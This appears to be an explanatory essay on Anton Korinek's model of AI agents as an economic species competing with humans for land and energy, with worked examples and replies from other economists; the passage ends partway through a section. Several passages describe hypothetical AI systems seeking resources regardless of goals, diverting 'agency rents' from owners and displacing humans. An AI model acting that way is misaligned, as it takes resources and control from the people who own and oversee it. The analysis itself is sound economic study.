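# Anton Korinek's model of AI agents as a competing economic species

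## Treating humans and machines as the same kind of economic entity

Economics has traditionally studied how societies divide scarce resources among people. Between 2017 and 2019 the economist Anton Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins University and later at the University of Virginia, built a model with two populations, humans and intelligent machines. Both use up resources, supply labor, and grow or shrink in number depending on how much they get. Korinek calls the machines artificially intelligent agents, or AIAs. They are machines, programs or similar entities that behave as if they pursued goals and use resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. He used the model to ask what determines the split between the two populations, whether an economy could run without people, and when people would be unable to afford what they need to live.

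The work began as a 2017 working paper and changed its title twice. Korinek presented it as *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) at the January 2018 economics meetings in Philadelphia. In August he summarized it at a Columbia University workshop in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018). The September version for the National Bureau of Economic Research was titled *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), and the version for a University of Virginia seminar was titled *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019). No full text of the paper appears to be publicly available. The remaining sources are the slides, a summary of a few pages in a 2017 paper Korinek wrote with Joseph Stiglitz, and some interviews, which together give the definitions and main results but omit most of the proofs.

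### Malthus's mechanism

The "return of Malthus" in the first title refers to Thomas Malthus, who published his theory of population in 1798. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes Malthus's economy as Y = A · F(T, L), where output Y depends on technology A, land T and labor L. Because land is fixed, each additional worker has less of it to work with, so the marginal product of labor (the extra output from one more worker) falls as the population rises. The marginal product sets the wage, and the population grows until the wage equals what a person needs to live. For example, if output is 10 times the square root of the number of workers, the marginal product is 5 divided by that square root. If a person needs 0.5 to live, the population settles at 100. If an invention then doubles the output of any given workforce, wages rise to 1 at first, but the population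 grows to 400 and wages fall back to 0.5. Landowners receive the output that does not go to wages, so only they gain from the invention in the long run.

Industrial countries escaped the Malthusian trap because technology and capital grew faster than population. Korinek's model brings back its mechanism by adding a second population that can also multiply and needs some of the same land and energy.

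### Four shared properties

Standard economics treats humans as agents and machines as objects. Korinek compared its descriptions of humans and machines and found that they match on every point.

| | Humans in standard economics | Machines in standard economics | Korinek's "entity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources taken in | consumption | investment | absorption |
| Contribution to output | labor | capital services | a factor of production |
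| Behavior | preferences | technology | any description equivalent to preferences |
| Change over time | population growth | new machines minus wear | a law of motion |

Absorption is any spending that maintains, improves or multiplies an entity, including a person's groceries and a server's power supply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, where he taught, "but the basic economic function is the same."

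The law of motion connects absorption to numbers:

N′ = G(x) · N

N is the number of entities of one kind in the current period, and N′ is the number in the next. The growth function G converts absorption per unit, x, into the growth factor N′/N. The population grows by 2 percent if G(x) is 1.02 and shrinks by 2 percent if it is 0.98. Subsistence absorption is the level of x at which G(x) equals 1. Korinek counts N in efficiency units, so a new server that does the work of three old ones counts as three.

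The textbook rule for capital, N′ = (1 − δ)N + X, already has this form. Here δ is the share of machines that wears out each period and X is total investment. Since X = xN, the growth function is G(x) = 1 − δ + x. The number of machines holds steady when x equals δ, so a machine's "subsistence" is the investment needed to replace what wears out.

For humans, Korinek lists several options. Most macroeconomic models fix the number of people or let it grow at a constant rate. One can also let N rise with spending on education and health care, which makes people more productive without increasing their number. In the Malthusian version, with natural population growth set to zero, people who absorb at least their subsistence income replace themselves, and a population that absorbs only 90 percent of it shrinks by a tenth per period. Familiar models are therefore special cases of his, and economists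 can adopt the framework without giving them up. Because the framework is so general, it predicts very little without further assumptions about G and production.

For the behavioral property, Korinek's later definitions require only some description of behavior with the same structure as preferences. In his January 2018 slides he made a stronger claim, that an entity can be described equivalently as maximizing a utility function or its own growth function. Taken literally, this fits people badly, because many families in rich countries could afford more children than they have. It fits slightly better when N is measured in efficiency units, because money spent on one child's schooling then also raises N.

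A machine can have all four properties without feeling or wanting anything. Korinek notes that absorbing resources requires neither consciousness nor a soul. In the 2019 slides, he also borrows a definition of agency from evolutionary psychology, in which an agent is a construct in the observer's mind. People attribute a goal to something because doing so helps them predict its behavior. By that definition, a chess program is an agent because assuming it is trying to win helps people predict its next move. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article based on interviews with Korinek, adds a more technical list of criteria from computer science, by which an intelligent agent acts autonomously, senses its environment, can change it, and has goals.

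The equations have no term for legal ownership either. They show how much each population absorbs, and the total has to equal output. If machines absorb only their upkeep, the numbers are the same whether one describes the machines as owned by humans or, as Korinek does, as "emancipated but broke".

### What could count as an AIA

Korinek counts both autonomous computer systems and large technology corporations as artificially intelligent agents (AIAs). He expects sufficiently intelligent computer systems to seek resources whatever their final goals. Large technology corporations, he argues, already use a great deal of resources to maintain and improve themselves, and they accumulate wealth while their shareholders have little control. He told the Darden School of Business that firms like Google and Facebook are the most tangible present-day AIAs, and the article cites the $20 billion that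 technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. Korinek places these firms in a longer line of collective entities that includes governments and religious institutions. The new development, in his view, is that algorithms may become stakeholders inside the firm, and he gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg against Facebook's algorithms.

If the rich can buy biological or technological enhancements that make them far more intelligent, they too may come to behave economically like a separate population with its own growth function. Unenhanced people would then compete with them much as they would with machines.

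These readings make the model more general but somewhat less precise. A corporation consists partly of people, and its spending on salaries becomes its employees' absorption. Anyone who counts both the firm and its employees as entities has to decide which of them to assign that money to.

Korinek gives a simpler example from history, the horse. Horses and humans lived in symbiosis for centuries, with horses supplying labor and humans supplying feed and stables. Then tractors made horses useless in agriculture, and the US horse population collapsed. He quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who warned in 1983 that human labor would decline as horse labor had, which was "first diminished and then eliminated by the introduction of tractors". The example fits the law of motion well, since the number of horses depended on what they received, and they received less once their work lost its value.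 The analogy to humans is weaker in one respect, because horses owned no land and had no vote.

### Measuring what machines absorb

In the 2019 slides, Korinek tried to estimate the split from the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, at annual rates. He counted consumer spending ($13.9 trillion, or 68 percent of GDP) as human absorption, private investment ($3.6 trillion, or 18 percent) as machine absorption, and government spending ($3.5 trillion, or 17 percent) as shared. The three add up to 103 percent because the country spent more than it produced, importing more than it exported. On the income side, he assigned machines $3.3 trillion, which is the accounts' estimate of wear on existing capital. Investment was $3.6 trillion, so machines received slightly more than their subsistence, although the comparison is rough because the figure for wear includes government property.

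Korinek considers the machine figure much too low. GDP counts only final goods, and the accounts treat most of what keeps AIAs running as an intermediate cost. The electricity that a company buys for its servers, for instance, never appears as investment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, plans to change part of this treatment by counting long-lived data as an asset in the 2028 revision of GDP (BEA 2026). Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, has already developed a method and experimental estimates, going back to 1997, for the data that firms produce for their own use.

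There is a large error in the other direction, though, because investment includes houses, hospitals and offices, which serve people. In 2025 private investment in structures, including housing, was $2.06 trillion, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures*, a series in the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That was 38 percent of total private investment, which was $5.46 trillion according to DBnomics' *Table 1.5.5. Gross Domestic Product, Expanded Detail*. Some of these structures were data centers and factories, but a great many were homes. Investment in computers and related equipment, the hardware closest to an AIA, was only $122 billion a year when Korinek did his exercise, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. That is about 3 percent of his $3.6 trillion. His 18 percent is a fair measure of spending on capital in general, but we can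 learn almost nothing from it about intelligent machines.

The narrower figure, computer investment, has since risen to an annual rate of $406 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the 2018 level. Most of the increase came after the end of 2024. With software and other information-processing equipment included, the total was $1.56 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. For 2025, FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* lists $627 billion for the equipment, which leaves about $755 billion for software. Data center investment is harder to isolate because official statistics count the buildings as construction and the servers as computers. The research group Epoch AI combines the two with its own estimate of networking equipment to track AI data center spending as a share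 of GDP. BEA (2026) announced in June that it would publish experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy within the year.

### Other signs, then and now

Korinek also pointed to developments that he thought were consistent with the rise of AIAs. The things AIAs need most, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley, were getting more expensive. Labor's share of income was falling, and technology companies were saving more of their profits.

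His most original sign concerns prices. People spend heavily on services that take a lot of human labor, while machines use chips and software, which don't take as much. The goods machines use should therefore get cheaper relative to those people buy, so growth measured with machine prices should look faster. If spending grows by 4 percent a year in dollars and consumer prices rise by 2 percent, people get about 2 percent more. If the price of machine goods falls by 10 percent, the same growth in spending buys about 16 percent more of them. Korinek estimated that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates while the human economy nearly stagnated. The Darden School of Business interview gives the period as a decade, while the school's *AI and the Future of Work* gives two decades for the machine economy.

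For hardware at least, nearly all of that growth must have come from falling prices. In dollars, the official computer series rose only from $98 billion in the second quarter of 2008 to $122 billion ten years later, a little over 2 percent a year. Lately, dollar spending has been soaring, and *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. Strictly, this price rise counts against Korinek, unless it turns out to reflect a temporary shortage. Another of his signs is that what AIAs need becomes more expensive, but he had in mind scarce inputs like land and skilled people, and computers are manufactured goods.

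Recent figures show something close to the competition for resources that the model describes. Real investment in computers grew at a 37.4 percent annual rate in the third quarter and software at 9.6 percent, while residential investment fell by 3.3 percent. These are first estimates, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised overall GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, partly because investment was higher than first thought. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centers squeezed out home building. Baker agrees that the AI boom is pulling construction workers away from other projects, but he also blames deportations for the shortage of workers and higher mortgage rates for the weak housing market.

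Baker calculates that the total wage bill, adjusted for inflation, rose just 0.6 percent over the year. That would fit a falling labor share, but labor's share can fall for many reasons unrelated to machine agency.

Investment booms also end. Computer investment nearly doubled between late 1994 and the third quarter of 2000, then dropped by a quarter within a year, and neither movement required a theory of competing species to explain it. The accounts can show how much money goes into computing and whether it grows faster than spending on people, but not who decided to spend it or whom the machines serve. The people who use a data center to answer their questions may be the same people who cannot find a builder.

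### Are they just capital?

The main objection to this approach is that a machine with an owner is just capital. A company buys servers because it expects to earn money from them, and its shareholders eventually spend that money on themselves. On this view, "machine absorption" is human consumption that people have chosen to postpone, as a farmer does by saving corn for seed, and the servers are not a rival population.

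Korinek replies by distinguishing who holds property rights from who actually decides how resources are allocated. He imagines a visitor from another galaxy who sees people carrying little black boxes and constantly checking them, and who could not easily tell who controls whom. "When they cry, we plug them into little outlets," the Darden School of Business quotes him as saying of the devices. He also points out that algorithms already screen job and loan applicants, trade in financial markets and influence what people buy, and that someone can hold legal title to a system without directing what it does. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026), he presents the same idea as a sequence of stages: a spreadsheet calculates and a human decides; a credit-scoring system recommends and a human approves; a trading algorithm decides within objectives that humans set; and, at the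 last stage, the AI interprets or sets the objectives itself. He thinks the economy is moving quickly from the second stage to the third.

The distinction is sound, and economists have long used it for managers and shareholders. It doesn't defeat the objection by itself, because delegating a decision is different from losing control of it. A firm that lets an algorithm set advertising prices can still switch it off when profits fall. For AIAs to be more than capital in an economic sense, they would have to keep resources that their owners would rather have spent otherwise. Korinek calls such gains "agency rents", and he reads the growing savings of technology companies as an early example. Those savings are weak evidence, since retained profits also raise the value of the shares, and shareholders may be happy to leave the money in the company.

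## How the model divides resources between humans and machines

Even if people own every machine, the machines use up part of what the economy produces. In his January 2018 slides, Korinek works out the division for the simplest case, an economy with a single good that humans live on and machines run on. Output is

Y = T^α · (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is the fixed factor, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines in efficiency units, and A_h and A_m measure how much work one unit of each can do. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed factor when markets are competitive. The remaining 1 − α goes to the humans and machines. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and it is convenient because the two shares stay the same however large the workforce becomes.

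The expression in brackets adds human work to machine work. If A_m is four times A_h, one machine replaces four people in every job, and no job needs a person. Economists call such inputs perfect substitutes, which is a strong assumption. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), Korinek describes the opposite case, in which a machine's output is worth nothing until a human gives final approval. Human work then becomes more valuable as machines multiply. That cannot happen in the one-good economy, because a human always earns A_h/A_m of what a machine earns.

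The outcome depends just as much on whether there is a fixed factor. In his August 2018 synopsis, Korinek describes a project with Stiglitz that also treats machine labor as a perfect substitute for human labor. They find that without a fixed factor, machines accumulate without limit, and workers are not necessarily hurt even though labor's share of income goes to zero. If there is a fixed factor, its owners receive the whole gain from the new technology, and workers lose.

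Two conditions complete the model. Total absorption has to equal output, and in a steady state, where neither population grows or shrinks, each human absorbs exactly the subsistence amount s_h and each machine exactly s_m. Together they give

s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y

Many pairs of L_h and L_m satisfy this equation. The efficient pairs, where more humans would mean fewer machines and vice versa, form a frontier. Korinek's January slides call it the dynamic Malthusian frontier, and his September slides call it the absorption frontier. One end is the human maximum, the largest number of people the economy can sustain, and the other is the machine maximum.

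### When machines make room for more people

Since machines need upkeep, it isn't obvious that a human population should want any. Korinek's first proposition gives the condition. Machines raise the largest sustainable human population only if

(1−α) A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

To see why, start with an economy of humans alone. They absorb everything they produce, so output per person is s_h, and average output per unit of work is s_h/A_h. Because land is fixed, one more unit of work adds only 1 − α times that average. A machine supplies A_m units of work, so the first machine adds (1 − α) A_m s_h/A_h to output. This leaves a surplus for people only if it exceeds the machine's upkeep, s_m, which rearranges to the condition above.

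Because of the factor 1 − α, a machine can be more productive than a person and still fail the test. Suppose land takes half of output, and a machine does one and a half times a person's work for the same upkeep. The machine adds only 0.75 of what it uses up, so keeping it would reduce the number of people the land can support. It would have to do more than twice a person's work to pass. If land took only a tenth of output, about 1.11 times would be enough.

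People in the human-only economy fail the same test, since the last person also adds less than they absorb. They survive because they live on land income as well as wages. The test applies only to machines because the human maximum is measured by the number of humans. For the machine maximum, the test applies to humans instead, and machines would keep them only if (1−α) A_h/s_h exceeded A_m/s_m.

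In his September 2018 slides, Korinek labels the low-productivity case "competition over resources" and describes more productive machines as symbiotic for humans. In this economy, humans may benefit from keeping machines, or machines from keeping humans, but never both, because 1 − α is less than 1. Korinek describes humans and AIAs today as symbiotic, as humans and horses once were. To represent a relationship that benefits both sides, the model needs some work that one side does and the other cannot easily take over.

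### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Korinek. Let α be 0.5, and let T, A_h, s_h and s_m all equal 1. The units are arbitrary, so a population of 1 could mean a billion. Output is then the square root of total work. Without machines, the human population is 1, and each person earns a wage of 0.5 and receives 0.5 in land income, which together just cover subsistence.

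Now introduce machines with A_m = 4, each of which does the work of four people for the same upkeep. Half of 4 is 2, which is more than 1, so they pass the test. At the human maximum, the last machine just covers its upkeep of 1. A machine's marginal product is 2/Y in this example, so output must be 2 and total work must be 4. That leaves two equations:

L_h + L_m = 2 (upkeep)

L_h + 4L_m = 4 (work)

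The solution is 1.33 humans and 0.67 machines. The human wage, 0.5/Y, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, the cost of having a machine do one person's work. Land income per person has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, which offsets the fall in wages.

If each side instead owns half the land, its upkeep has to equal its wages plus half the land income, which is 0.25Y:

L_h = 0.5L_h/Y + 0.25Y

L_m = 2L_m/Y + 0.25Y

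The two populations also add up to Y, so output is about 3.11, with 0.93 humans and 2.18 machines. The table lists these results and three other cases.

| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Output | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with no machines in existence | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Humans own all of it | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Humans own nine-tenths | 1.31 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
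| Each side owns half | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.11 | 0.16 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.13 |

The wage in the last row is what a human would earn if there were any humans. It is an eighth of the subsistence level, so nobody could live on it.

With half the land, the human population is smaller than it was before machines existed. It needs five-ninths of the land to stay at its original level of 1. As in any Malthusian model, all the gains at the human maximum go to supporting more people, each as poor as before. If the population stayed at 1 for some other reason, the same machines would raise each person's income from 1 to 1.25.

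These figures treat humans as a group that shares its land income equally. A person who owned no land would have only the wage of 0.25, a quarter of what they need. So the human maximum requires that humans as a group own the land and that the income reaches everyone. Distributing the income is a matter of politics among humans, and Korinek points to one way of doing it in his synopsis. Governments can tax fixed factors such as land without distorting the economy, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

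### Who commands the land

Each point on the frontier corresponds to a division of the fixed factor, land, between humans and machines. In a competitive economy, humans and machines each receive the marginal product of their labor, and landowners receive the income from land. The more land machines own, the more machines there are. In his September slides, Korinek describes an economy's position on the frontier as "command over resources".

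At the human maximum, machines earn only their upkeep, and humans receive their own wages plus all the land income. Korinek interprets the machines in this case as either owned by humans or "emancipated but broke". Freeing the machines would therefore not reduce human income in this model, as long as the machines acquired no land.

Korinek lists several ways an economy could move away from the human maximum. AIAs might legally start out with an endowment of resources, or accumulate them by being more productive or more patient than humans. Outside the market, a more intelligent party can extract income from a less intelligent one, and a stronger party can take things by force. His example is the computer virus, which uses electricity and processing time without buying them.

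Machines that earn only their upkeep cannot save, so they could accumulate resources only while they earned more than that, for instance after an improvement had raised their output and before their numbers had caught up. The law would determine who keeps the surplus. If machines are property, their owners collect it, so greater productivity alone never makes a machine a landowner. Likewise, a patient agent can save only the income it is allowed to keep.

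In the January slides, another reason for leaving the human maximum is that sufficiently intelligent machines might divert "agency rents" from their owners. In the example, if machines obtain a tenth of the land income, their number rises by 44 percent and the number of humans falls by less than 2 percent. The frontier is flat near its highest point, the human maximum, so the first losses are almost too small to notice, which is somewhat worrying because later ones are much larger. When the human share of the land falls from nine-tenths to half, the human population shrinks by almost 30 percent.

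### An economy without human buyers

The last row of the table describes an economy with no people in it. Many people think such an economy is impossible, because if machines do all the work and people have no wages, nobody is left to buy what the machines make. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, traces the argument to books by Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. Ford wrote that an economy built on mass-market production must decline once automation goes far enough, because the people who buy the products depend on jobs for their income. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional market memo dated June 2028, extends the argument to a scenario in which AI replaces white-collar workers, their spending collapses, and the national accounts fill up with "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the real economy.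 The memo's writers add that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

In his January slides, Korinek rejects as a fallacy the claim that humans are needed to provide demand. At the machine maximum in the example, four machines produce 4 units of output. They receive 2 as wages and 2 as land income, and they spend all 4 on upkeep, so every unit has a buyer. CitriniResearch is right that machines don't go to restaurants, but an economy run for machines would produce electricity, chips and replacement parts instead of restaurant meals, and the machines would buy them.

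In general, producing something generates an income of the same value for someone. Tyler Cowen relies on this principle in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a reply to the CitriniResearch scenario. He concludes, more reassuringly, that AI owners cannot earn billions from a flood of new goods unless prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot of them, because the revenue would otherwise have no source. Korinek's model supports the principle but not this conclusion, because at the machine maximum the revenue comes from other machines. Cowen is more convincing when he questions whether machines would be the scarce factor and suggests that regions with energy and data centers might gain the most. In the example, too, half of all income goes to whoever owns the land.

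Imas works out what a collapse in demand would require. He imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers have no income, total demand is 200 units, and equipment that could produce 10,000 sits idle. In his numerical version, labor's share of income drops from 60 to 5 percent and output falls by nearly half. This happens only if the owners have all they want and their savings are not invested, for example because interest rates cannot fall far enough. Imas considers this combination unlikely, since people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably step in.

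Unlike those island owners, Korinek's AIAs reinvest everything they receive in themselves, and their demand for resources has no limit. On the island, AIAs would use the idle equipment to build more equipment. If machines really behaved this way, there would be little reason to worry about weak demand, but the fish and coconuts would still be at risk because the machines would want the beach for their own use.

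The model can't rule out a slump, because it assumes that absorption equals output in every period. With only one good, it also leaves out the cost of shifting production from restaurants to power plants. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Korinek says that in the long run the economy produces what the people with income spend it on, but that production cannot change overnight and a wave of automation could cause a recession in the meantime. CitriniResearch's story is therefore more plausible as an account of two bad years than of a permanent condition.

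The machine maximum shows that an economy without people is logically consistent. Korinek's wording is mostly careful on this point. In his August slides, he calls an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" conceivable. In the September slides, he calls it possible, but he also claims to demonstrate its "feasibility", which overstates the result if he means engineering feasibility. The equation for output already assumes that machines can do every job without human help, including mining, construction and the repair of other machines, and a machine-only economy follows almost immediately from that assumption. The algebra doesn't show whether machines will ever be able to do all these jobs, or whether humans would let them own the land.

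The model does not imply that an economy without people would be worth having. Output doubles from 2 at the human maximum to 4 at the machine maximum, while the human population falls from 1.33 to zero, so anyone who judged the two by GDP would choose the economy without people. In a December 2025 talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek repeated that the economy can function without people and added, "I do think that's not what we want." When Korinek and Lockwood (2026) modelled an AI that owns all capital and spends part of its output on its own goals, they gave that spending no weight in social welfare.

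## Why humans could lose the long-run race, and what would prevent it

The absorption frontier describes an economy whose technology stands still. Korinek's main claim about the long run is about what happens when machines keep improving, so that A_m, the work one machine can do, grows without end. In his January 2018 slides, Korinek states that the marginal product of human labor and the number of humans then both go to zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

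1. Humans remain at the human maximum, which he glosses as machines having no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods humans consume.
3. Human labor is essential for at least one good that machines cannot do without.

Korinek calls this the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population", a pun on the name for Malthus's theory. He says it holds for any number of goods and any production function, but the slides give no proof.

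The first condition would hold if the law treated every machine as property and humans kept all the land. The second would hold if machines ran on solar power in orbit and minerals from the moon while people kept farming the Earth. This is demanding because it fails as soon as machines have a use for anything that food production needs, such as a wheat field that could hold solar panels. The third would hold if machines could not run without the kind of human approval described earlier, but not if humans supplied only a luxury that machines could give up.

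### Why machines would pull ahead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz explain why humans could lose the long-run race. A Malthusian economy has one technology for turning labor and resources into goods, and another for turning goods into more workers. Machines are getting better at both. They produce more per unit, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. People still need about as much food and housing as before, because human biology changes slowly.

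In the model, machine productivity A_m rises and machine upkeep s_m falls, while a person's productivity and needs barely change. If A_m/s_m doubled every two years, machines would go from doing four times a person's work for the same upkeep to 16 times in four years. Actual growth would probably be slower, because doubling computing power doesn't necessarily double the useful work done.

Machines also have to use these gains to multiply. Korinek expects them to seek resources whatever their final goals, based on Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it survives, improves itself and holds more resources. "This looks a lot like what (other) living beings do", Korinek writes in his 2019 slides. The argument explains why machines would want to accumulate resources, but not how they would get the legal right or the means to do so. Machines could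 also multiply without this motive. If a company put all its profits into more servers, the machine population would grow just as fast, whatever goals the servers had.

Humans could lose the race even if the machines aren't hostile. UVA Darden's *What if humans are no longer Earth's most intelligent beings* points out that even AI systems that respected human life would probably use a lot of land and energy, which would make both more expensive for people.

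Korinek and Stiglitz expect the early years to look like an ordinary productivity boom. Workers with the wrong skills lose income, but humanity as a whole gains from trading with machines, which mostly consume things that people hardly use, such as silicon. Programmers and owners of intellectual property do especially well. Later, machines become so numerous that they compete with people for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what most people can pay.

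Eventually the human population shrinks. This can happen without starvation if more and more people decide they cannot afford the space and education they want for their children, and so have too few to replace themselves. Korinek and Stiglitz also mention stranger ways of getting by, including drugs that reduce the body's energy needs and uploading oneself into an energy-efficient simulation.

A decline of this kind would be hard to recognize. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in many countries while incomes were rising, so a shrinking population would not by itself show that humans were losing the race. A steady rise in the prices of food, housing and energy relative to earnings would be stronger evidence.

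### Testing the claim on the worked example

The table checks the proposition against the earlier numerical example, in which land takes half of output. A_m rises from 4 to 16, and each side's share of the land stays the same.

| Who owns the land | Humans, A_m = 4 | Humans, A_m = 16 | Wage, A_m = 4 | Wage, A_m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans own all of it | 1.33 | 4.27 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Each side owns half | 0.93 | 3.15 | 0.16 | 0.041 |
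| Humans own a tenth | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.033 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

Wages fall by about three-quarters in every row, even when humans own everything. In that case the wage follows the cost of machine work, which has dropped from a quarter to a sixteenth. So staying at the human maximum maintains the human population but doesn't protect wages. In the machine-only economy, a landless human would earn 0.031, about 3 percent of what they need.

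The number of humans rises in every row where they own any land. When they own half the land, their number rises from 0.93 to 3.15, because land income grows with output, which rises from 3.1 to 12.1. Their share of the land would have to fall to about 12 percent to bring their number back to 0.93.

This contradicts the proposition as Korinek words it. Humans with half the land are not at the human maximum, machines have a use for the land, and no job requires a person, yet the human population grows. The reason applies beyond this example, because people who own land can always farm it themselves. If humans in the example farmed their half without ever trading with machines, they could sustain a population of 0.5 however productive machines became, so the human population can go to zero only if humans stop owning land.

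Korinek's comment about property rights suggests he assumes that machines allowed to own land would keep acquiring more. That may be right, but it depends on law, saving and power, and doesn't follow from the production function.

### Jobs that don't pay enough to live on

Asked about comparative advantage in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), Korinek answered that the theory predicts mutually beneficial exchange, but not that the terms will be good enough for people to make a living. The theory, a common reply to fears about automation, holds that even if machines are better at everything, both sides gain when people do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest and trade for the rest.

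Comparative advantage guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would alone. That guarantee has some value for a landowner, who would still have a farm without trade. A landless person would have nothing without trade, so even a wage of 0.031 is consistent with the theory.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025), Barnett makes the same point at greater length. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, so deploying it is like adding a huge number of workers. New equipment and inventions could keep wages from falling for years, and might even raise them. But invention cannot continue at a constant rate forever. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable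 universe. Once invention slows, land and energy become the limit, and each additional worker lowers everyone's pay.

In Malthus's economy, wages stop falling at human subsistence, but with AGI they can fall to the cost of running a machine. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He bases the 20-year figure on the possibility that AGIs will multiply much faster than factories and railroads, which would then become the bottleneck. The argument from physical limits has little bearing on that figure.

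The best reply is by the economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). Full automation raises output and lowers the share of it that goes to workers, so wages can move either way. He compares several production functions, in which K is capital, including robots, L is human labor, and A and B measure how productive they are:

- If Y = AK + BL, the wage is B, however many robots there are.
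- If Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))², robots can do everything but still complement people a little, and wages rise as robots multiply.
- If Y = √(AK + BL), wages fall as robots multiply.

Wages fall reliably only in the last case, which combines perfect substitution with decreasing returns, meaning that twice as many workers and robots produce less than twice as much. Korinek assumes both in his one-good economy. Trammell thinks returns are roughly constant today, because natural resources take only a small share of income. However, he also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. If machines that work alone improve faster than tools that help people, investors will move their money from the tools to the machines. Barnett replied that he had named almost the same conditions, and the two seem to differ mainly in how likely they think those conditions are.

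Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025) gives a formula for how closely machines must substitute for human work before wages fall. If all technical progress goes into machines, wages rise only when the share of output that does not go to land is greater than ρ, a measure of substitutability that equals 1 for perfect substitutes. The review puts the share of natural resources below 5 percent, so wages would fall only if ρ were above roughly 0.95. At that level, a 1 percent rise in the price of human work relative to machine work would lead firms to use 20 percent less human work relative to machines. In the worked example, where land takes half of output, wages would fall at any ρ above 0.5.

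### How scarce land and energy would have to be

The land share also affects how quickly wages fall. If humans and AI agents are perfect substitutes and land takes half of output, the wage halves whenever total work quadruples. If land takes 5 percent, the wage halves only after a millionfold increase. The worked example therefore shows wages falling much faster than current figures would suggest.

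Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will put a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future. They write that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, and that rare-earth metals are widespread in the crust and can be mined with enough energy. In the earlier paper, Korinek and Stiglitz also consider the possibility that AI might remove one resource limit after another, eventually by collecting energy beyond the Earth.

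Abundance of this kind mostly delays the problem. The 5 percent share reflects today's demand and could change. Trammell and Korinek note that if production requires a resource that nothing can easily replace, the resource's share of income eventually rises to 100 percent. Even in their milder case, where the share stays fixed, wages go to zero when machines are perfect substitutes for people. People also need more than energy, since most food grows on sunlit land with water.

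### Work that people might keep

Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that humans may remain in demand for childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They add that real spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, although engines replaced both for most purposes.

Most of these jobs would not satisfy Korinek's third condition, because the customers are other humans. A nanny or a priest can live on what human landowners pay, but this only spreads land income among people, so it stops working if humans have no land income. Oversight is the only one of these jobs that machines themselves could need, and only for as long as they cannot operate without human approval.

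Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, offers a different reason why some work may stay human. He divides work into bottlenecks, which growth depends on, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. In his model, all the bottleneck work is automated, but people may still do some of the supplementary work. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his view, most jobs are not important enough to bother replacing. The jobs that remain could still be poorly paid, because wages in the model settle at what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. For example, if the computing power needed to do an hour of someone's work could earn 50 cents elsewhere, that person's wage would be 50 cents an hour.

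Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labor's share of income will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise in absolute terms. It adds that even if that share stayed above zero, it might go to a few top entertainers.

Low wages would matter much less to people with other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, partly because people also earn money from investments. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation, but the worked example gives their prediction limited support, because human landowners in it prosper while wages fall.

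### Why people might give up their land

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that humans would be tempted to sell their land to machines because humans may be less patient, and because superintelligent machines may earn more from the same land and so offer a higher price.

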